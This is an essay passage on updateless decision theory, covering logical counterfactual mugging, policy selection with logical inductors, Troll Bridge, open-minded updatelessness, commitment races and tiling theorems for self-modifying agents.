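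An agent that hasn't worked out the digit gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, so a policy of paying is worth as much as it was with the coin. But a computer can find the 10,000th digit of pi in a fraction of a second. Once the agent has done so and found that the digit is even, paying costs it $100, and "the digit is odd" is a false statement of arithmetic that can't be true in any consistent world. After losing a coin toss, the agent could still describe a consistent world in which it had won.

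An agent following UDT does not update on what it observes, but Dai's original proposal doesn't settle whether it should update on what it calculates. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency seems to require the agent to ignore its calculations as well. An AI that is willing to bet on the digit now would want its later self to honour the bet, and would rewrite itself to ensure that it did. It would then have to keep a fixed "logical prior" for ever, and go on paying even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

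One reader replied that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to judge what the agent would do after finding it to be even, and no correct calculation has that result. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent and tells it that the digit is even. The simulated agent can check, find that the digit is odd, and work out that it is in a simulation. It loses nothing by paying there, so it pays and the real agent collects $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent checks and keeps its $100. An agent that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd therefore gets the better outcome whether the digit is odd or even. UDT has a reason to pay on an even digit only if the predictor can work out how the agent would respond to an incorrect calculation.

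Researchers tried to define a logical prior at a 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt, which gives every complete set of beliefs about mathematics a quality score between 0 and 1, even if the set is inconsistent. The score is the chance that the set passes a randomly chosen check of local consistency, so a set with only a few errors scores close to 1. The method fails when the predictor has to evaluate "if a digit of pi were different, the agent would pay". A set of beliefs that gets the digit wrong must contain an error somewhere, and the score doesn't ensure that the error is in the beliefs about the calculation of pi rather than those about the agent's behaviour.

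### When more computing power makes an agent lose

The bet in which an agent loses money by having time to calculate a digit is rather contrived, but Drescher proposed a case in which having more time costs the agent $1,000,000 in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and learn its forecast. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code. The agent learns whether the opaque box is full, treats this as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee that the agent will do this whatever it learns, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too slow to calculate the forecast could have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

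*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise by giving the agent and the predictor different axioms. One uses Peano arithmetic. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger and prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. Each looks for proofs about the other, and the agent searches for the largest payoffs first. The outcome depends on which of them has the stronger axioms:

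| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs of limited length | Peano arithmetic, no limit | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs of limited length | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's axioms let it trust the predictor's proofs. It can show that if it takes one box, the predictor will have proved this and filled the box. In the second, the agent has unlimited time, so it can follow the predictor's search to the end and learn the forecast. It can then prove what taking both boxes is worth, which is $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. It takes both, and the predictor proves that it will.

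A reader suggested that the second agent may be right to two-box, because its axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that this agent proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. The set-up is also open to doubt, because an agent that can compute the forecast could do the opposite, so no predictor this slow could be right about every agent of this kind.

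Dai found the same difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation. Agent B has 3↑↑↑3 steps, a tower of exponents made of more than 7 trillion 3s. While B considers what its choice implies, it is likely to simulate A and learn what A does. A's choice then looks fixed to B, and with the payoffs used earlier, B gets 1 more by defecting, whatever A has done. If A foresees this, it defects too, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

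Dai thought that A should turn itself into a program K instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. K simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within some time limit. If B learns by simulation that A has become K, it can also become K in time, in which case both cooperate and B gets 2. Otherwise A defects and B gets at most 1. So B becomes K, and learning A's choice early no longer does any harm.

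### UDT2

Dai generalised this idea in January 2011 in a message to a private mailing list, which he later reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Instead of picking a policy, as UDT1.1 does, UDT2 picks a program for the agent to become and how long the agent should think before becoming it. The mathematical intuition module runs continuously, and every so often the agent interrupts it to ask, for each possible program T, what would follow if the agent became T at that moment. One option is to let the module keep running and ask again later. The agent becomes the T with the highest expected utility and returns whatever T returns on its input.

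UDT2 may also solve the problem in which two copies must give different answers. Each copy can turn itself into a program that returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, as long as their intuition modules treat the changes the two copies make as correlated. The agent then doesn't need a built-in instruction to ignore its number until the end.

Two more of Dai's problems show why an agent's thinking time can matter as much as its answer. In the first, the predictor runs the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the opaque box only if the agent has decided by then to take just that box. The real agent can think for 10²⁰⁰ steps without penalty, but if it uses them all, it finds the box empty even if it decides to take only that box. In the second, the predictor uses 10¹⁰⁰ steps and any shortcuts it can find to guess which of a million boxes the agent will choose, then puts $1 million in each of the others.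 The agent gets 10⁵⁰ more steps than the predictor had. A quick decision is likely to be a mistake here because the agent wants to be hard to predict.

UDT2 takes thinking time into account, but Dai never defined it precisely. It still relies on the intuition module, which now has to evaluate the consequences of turning into any possible program at any time. When he reposted the proposal, Dai wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

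### Logical inductors and stopping early

By 2016 researchers had a precise candidate for part of the module's work, the logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced that year. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the subject with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody can calculate this digit, but it seems reasonable to give each possible value a probability of 1/10. A logical inductor works like a betting market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. A theorem prover gradually works out which statements are true, while simple programs buy and sell shares. The algorithm sets prices so that no program with limited computing time can make unlimited profits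 while risking only a limited amount. So if no fast program can predict a certain series of digits, the price of "this digit is even" settles near 1/2 until the market has had time to calculate the digit.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that has time to run a logical inductor for n steps. The agent first runs it for far fewer steps, such as log n, which is about 20 in base 2 if n is a million. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes in the inductor's final beliefs and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and takes the action the policy returns. The final beliefs play the same part as the input X in UDT1.1, so the agent decides in advance how it will respond to what it later calculates. It sometimes picks a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to.

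Demski's results are about what the agent does in the long run, as n grows. In the five-and-ten problem, it learns to take the $10 because it finds out what each bill is worth by sometimes choosing at random. In counterfactual mugging, it learns to pay when the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate. Like UDT, it also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

The method also solves Drescher's problem if the early stage is short enough. At that stage the agent hasn't had time to work out the forecast, so it still treats the forecast as depending on its policy. The predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chooses. If it puts money in the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to one-box every time. If it fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the agent can two-box nearly 5% of the time and gain almost $50 on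 average.

Demski gives another case in which the agent may not exist. Somebody builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. An agent that picks its policy before it knows whether it exists will plant the flowers. But this method fails if the agent starts out knowing, from its axioms or senses, that it exists, because it then has no earlier stage at which to pick its policy.

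### The troll bridge and the choice of when to stop

Demski's agent can fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses during one of its random explorations, a troll under the bridge blows it up and the agent gets 0. The best policy is to cross whenever it isn't exploring, but Demski argues that the agent will end up staying put.

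Suppose the early stage can prove that crossing leads to 0. The agent will then choose a policy of not crossing, so it will cross only if it is exploring, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does lead to 0. So if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Even an agent that starts out believing that crossing is safe will eventually find this proof. A shorter early stage only delays this, because the early stage still grows with n. Random exploration, which was supposed to correct this kind of pessimism, fails here because the agent experiences only the crossings that the troll punishes.

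Demski had only sketched the proof, and it was doubted by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 100% as soon as the prover proves something, a theorem against crossing would make that trader lose all its wealth at once. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor whose prices move more gradually.

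Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on how long the early stage should be. If the stage is too long, the agent learns the digit or the forecast before choosing a policy. If it is too short, the agent chooses while its beliefs are still chaotic. A designer who wants the agent to pay on easier digits of pi has to shorten the stage, which makes the agent take sillier mathematical possibilities seriously. The agent also can't reconsider its policy later unless the policy happens to allow it.

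The method does offer a different view of logical counterfactuals, since Demski suspects that no single correct account of them exists. An agent with less computing power can't yet see which of its outputs are impossible, so it can use ordinary conditioning to work out what each would lead to. The answer varies somewhat with the amount of computing power. Demski thinks no one answer is the correct one, although some come close to what people mean when they ask "what if".

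Later work has not removed the trade-off. Several years later, in a discussion below Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which still earlier beliefs would decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto, who had tried something similar with colleagues, replied that extra stages protect better against learning too much but also give more influence to the silliest beliefs. He argued that no general method can find the right stopping point, because finding it requires already knowing which information the agent should ignore. Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about what to ignore. He warned that an AI that ignores too much could hand control to beings that people don't believe exist, while one that learns too much could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

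## The same lost toss, every week: which prior should the policy be judged by?

Ordinary coins also raise the question of how much an agent should ignore. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), the predictor from counterfactual mugging asks for $100 after a lost toss, and the agent pays. A week later the predictor returns, explains that it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100, as it will every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have brought the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after losing.

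By the original prior, each payment is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, so the totals keep growing:

| Weeks | Paid so far | Gain if the toss had been won | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 52 | $5,200 | $520,000 | $257,400 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |

After a year the agent is $5,200 poorer, and it knows that nobody will ever receive the $520,000. A UDT agent pays in week 53 anyway, because the next payment is again worth $4,950 by its prior. (Demski treats utility as proportional to dollars and discounts later weeks, which keeps the endless sum finite.)

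Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay once will feel foolish paying by the hundredth week, and more so if a digit of pi replaces the coin. But the agent knew from the start that it had lost and learns nothing more about the toss after the first week, so anyone who would pay in week 1 and refuse in week 100 has to explain what changed. One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought UDT's behaviour here was fine.

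### Lizard World

Demski's stronger argument is that a real agent has to find out what kind of world it lives in, so it needs a broad prior that includes many strange worlds. People who say that UDT pays after a lost toss assume instead that the agent's prior matches the problem as described, and that nothing else in the prior matters.

In one of these, Lizard World, the inhabitants reward any agent whose policy is to update, much like the earlier predictor who rewards people for refusing. If the prior gives this world an even chance, any reward above $4,950 makes the agent refuse to pay the predictor, even after learning that it is on Earth. If the prior gives it one chance in a million, the reward has to be about $5 billion, but a broad prior may well include a world with a reward that large.

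Demski adds that learning doesn't solve the agent's problem. Even if it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards, UDT still requires it to act for the lizards' reward. Demski concedes that an updating agent with a broad prior also has to worry about unlikely heavens and hells, but it has ways to deal with them that UDT lacks here.

### How far back to stand

UDT doesn't always ignore evidence, though. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a mugging with smaller stakes, in which the agent pays $10 after heads to get $100 after tails. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12.

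What the agent should do depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do after seeing these same ten heads, paying costs 11/12 × $10 = $9.17 on average and gains 1/12 × $100 = $8.33. The agent should refuse, as if it had updated on the practice tosses, because the 11/12 probability of heads is above the break-even value of 10/11. If the predictor instead sets the chance of a prize equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over everything the practice tosses could have shown, then being willing to pay after ten heads also helps the agent in cases where it saw something else. Per unit of probability of seeing ten heads, paying then gains 1/2 × $100 = $50 and still costs $9.17, so the agent should pay.

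A UDT agent therefore judges its policy by its prior from before the toss, as the predictor does. This is sensible when that prior describes the predictor correctly, but such an early prior can also give weight to the lizards, which don't exist.

Demski considers a rule under which the agent eventually takes every fact into account. The agent follows UDT using what it knew at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps advancing. Suppose the lag is ten weeks. The agent pays the weekly predictor ten times, for a total of $1,000, and then stops because the lost toss has become part of its prior. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the same agent would always pay, because that week's toss would not yet be part of its prior. It would win about half the tosses and actually gain an average of $4,950 a week.

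By the original prior, following the rule and stopping after ten payments is worth $49,500 over a year, while paying all year is worth $257,400. Before the toss, the agent would want to rewrite itself so that it never stopped, which is the same inconsistency that defenders of UDT find in CDT and EDT. One could keep UDT and choose a prior in which no old outcome matters forever, but an imagined critic in Demski's essay objects that this is delusional unless the world really is like that. Demski uses the rule to show that UDT can fail to learn, but doesn't insist on it. It is an open problem whether some rich prior would let UDT learn and still pay in cases like the mugging.

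### Revising the prior without updating

Open-minded updatelessness is a compromise in which the agent may change its prior, but not simply because it has seen how things turned out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin developed it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that have overlooked a possibility, like a player who discovers a rule halfway through a board game. A closed-minded agent sticks to its old plan, which the new rule may make impossible. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior.

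Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict her, and dares only if he foresees that she would respond by swerving. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever he does. Then he dares, and it occurs to her that some drivers might be "crazy" and dare regardless. If she should have given such drivers a prior probability c, her policies are worth

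Always dare: (1 − c) × 0 + c × (−10) = −10c

Swerve if he dares: −1

With c = 0.2, daring is worth −2, so she changes her plan and swerves. With c = 0.05, it is worth −0.5, so she keeps her plan to dare, even though he has already dared and she will crash. An updating agent would swerve in both cases.

A normal driver can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can dare so that she thinks of them, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of manipulation, and they choose optimality. When a reader objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that the agent loses nothing in expectation, because it does what it would have chosen if it had known everything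 at the start.

That answer is right if c is right. But the principle of indifference gives crazy drivers a probability of 1/2, and considering how evolution might produce them could give a very different figure. An opponent who controls which possibilities Alice hears about, and when, may also be able to influence her choice of prior. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose it. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for example because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict.

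None of this stops the weekly payments, because the agent knew from the start that the coin could fall either way. Demski needs a broader version, in which the agent can also revise its prior when it finds better principles for choosing one. One of the original authors commented below *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they had meant to allow this too. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* entry, last edited by Demski in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

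Demski defends the broader version by asking what prior a designer should give a UDT agent that already has the right utility function. If the prior is too broad, the agent makes sacrifices for worlds the designer doesn't believe in. If it contains too much knowledge, the agent refuses bargains the designer would have wanted. The obvious choice is the designer's own prior, but nobody can write that down exactly. Suppose the designer has narrowed it to two candidates, and the agent could work out which is correct. The designer would want the agent to do that and use the correct one, instead of compromising between them forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

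The argument is persuasive for an AI that is learning somebody else's prior. It is less clear how an agent can tell whether its prior was wrong or it just lost a fair bet. Demski thinks some condition separates the two cases but isn't sure what it is.

### A bargain between the two outcomes

One way to choose a prior is to treat it as the result of a bargain between possible worlds. Demski gives a toy example in which the agent has $500 and the predictor will ask for $100 five times, always about the same toss. Instead of averaging its final balances in the two outcomes, the agent maximises their product, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining:

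| Payments | Balance if the toss was won | Balance if it was lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This fits the intuition that one payment is reasonable and endless payments are not, but Demski admits the argument is hand-waving. The losing side gets nothing for its money, so it has no reason to bargain unless the toss is part of a larger deal.

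Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes the idea more concrete. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses, and the agent picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains under each hypothesis, compared with an agent that updates. The choice of policy depends heavily on how the prior is divided. Under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950 per toss, which favours paying. If "won" and "lost" are separate hypotheses, paying only loses money under "lost", which rules it out.

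### Commitment races

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first will win if the other driver can still swerve. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents who choose only by consequences may therefore rush to commit themselves, with disastrous results if they commit too soon. He describes a friend who threatened during a board game to make him lose if he made a certain move. Kokotajlo made a point of not giving in. He argues that when agents can read one another's thoughts, they cannot bluff and are under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further.

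Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve the problem of such conflicts and can make it worse, although some people expect it to keep superintelligent AIs out of them. An agent that waits to see what its opponent does, and then makes its best response, lets the opponent control its choice. It can lose in the same way by thinking carefully about what the opponent will probably do, because an opponent that foresees this will dare. So an agent may do better, by its prior, if it commits before thinking much.

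Suppose two AIs face Alice's payoffs. An AI that waits will find that the other has dared, and will swerve for −1. One that commits to daring gets 0, or −10 if the other has committed too. Committing is better if the chance that the other has committed is below 10%. If each AI puts that chance at 5%, each expects −0.5 from committing, so both commit and get −10. Exact copies could avoid the crash by treating their choices as one, but the argument concerns agents that don't believe their choices are so closely linked.

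Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so knowing more can't spoil its plans. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns, using a prior that may be badly wrong about other agents. It can't learn everything first and then choose which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

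Another reader suggested making bullying unprofitable. Suppose the AIs could toss a shared coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each on average. If one AI commits to daring instead, the other can dare back 6% of the time. The bully then gets 0.06 × (−10) = −0.6 on average, which is worse than sharing the coin. The other AI gets −1.54, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving. Soto replied that this works only if the bully accepts the same idea of fairness. A bully with a different idea might punish the other AI for trying to enforce its own.

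A simpler proposal is for an agent to be updateless about observations but always update on calculations, so that it never has a reason to stop thinking. A reviewer of Demski's essay favoured a similar division between physics and logic. This would reduce the pressure to commit early, but the agent would refuse to pay in the pi version of counterfactual mugging. Soto doubted that all agents would adopt it, since one that didn't might gain by committing early against those that did.

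Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. He thinks it less likely than not that superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into such races, though knowledge of how real agents think might make the danger small in practice. For instance, if developers saw that a new AI was about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things that seem safe for it to know.

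### When an agent would keep its own rule

When Demski defended open-minded updatelessness in 2024, he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would choose to remain one. *Understanding Trust* supplies some theorems of this kind. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it doesn't want to remove it from its later selves. They want to know when safeguards would survive in an AI that can rewrite its own code.

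Their first theorem covers UDT1.1 and needs only one substantial assumption, that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The two are equally good under this assumption, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent.

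Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent chooses everything at once, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. UDT1.0 chooses one output at a time, which is more realistic, but it might rewrite itself to fix its coordination failures. Their main theorem says that a UDT1.0 agent won't strictly prefer any self-modification if five conditions hold:

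- Each self-modification changes the response to one other observation and can't trigger further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then choosing it anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1.0, though not what it will choose.
- It is certain that its separate choices will fit together.
- It expects a choice made by maximising to turn out at least as well as the best option it can now identify.

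The last condition is stronger than it looks. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own probabilities in a way that no practical system yet can. A 2025 sequel relaxes the treatment of self-modification. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), it gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of setting aside a special class of actions whose effects are certain.

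These theorems don't show that the agent's prior is good. Lizard World counts as fair because the lizards reward a policy regardless of the reasoning that produced it. A UDT1.1 agent that believed in Lizard World would keep its decision rule and go on refusing the predictor on Earth. Demski had guessed that an agent with such a foolish prior would probably rewrite itself, but under the assumptions of the first theorem it has no reason to. The case for open-mindedness therefore has to come from outside the agent's prior or from the limits on what it can compute.

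### Dai's second thoughts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure whether the theory he had started was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had said that this line of thought replaces one big problem, the dispute over Newcomb's problem, with several. He soon added that his criticism was probably unfair, because UDT did look like a clear advance at first and nobody knew its problems would stay open so long.

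His list of seven puzzles includes commitment races, logical counterfactuals, and whether the question "Which copy am I?" is really a question about values. It also includes the practical problem that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out mathematically how its choices relate to those of others, which humans can't do.

Another puzzle takes the earlier case, in which a CDT program exploits TDT programs, and extends it to a whole population. Suppose 99% of agents follow UDT, 1% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They are paired to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and the UDT agents do best to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, the UDT agents average 1.98 and the CDT agents average 2.98. So a CDT agent in this population would not want to become a UDT agent, which weakens the argument that other agents would choose UDT if they could. One reader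 answered that the CDT agents benefit from being few, since any small group that coordinated for its own good could exploit a large one that did the same. But Dai pointed out that UDT agents gain no such advantage when they are the minority.

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop infra-Bayesian theory, thought Dai was too pessimistic. In her view, none of the early attempts to formalise UDT is correct, but later work on learning supports the intuition behind UDT and much of its advice. Dai replied that in philosophy an approach often looks close to a final answer until new problems appear. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to how people make progress in philosophy.
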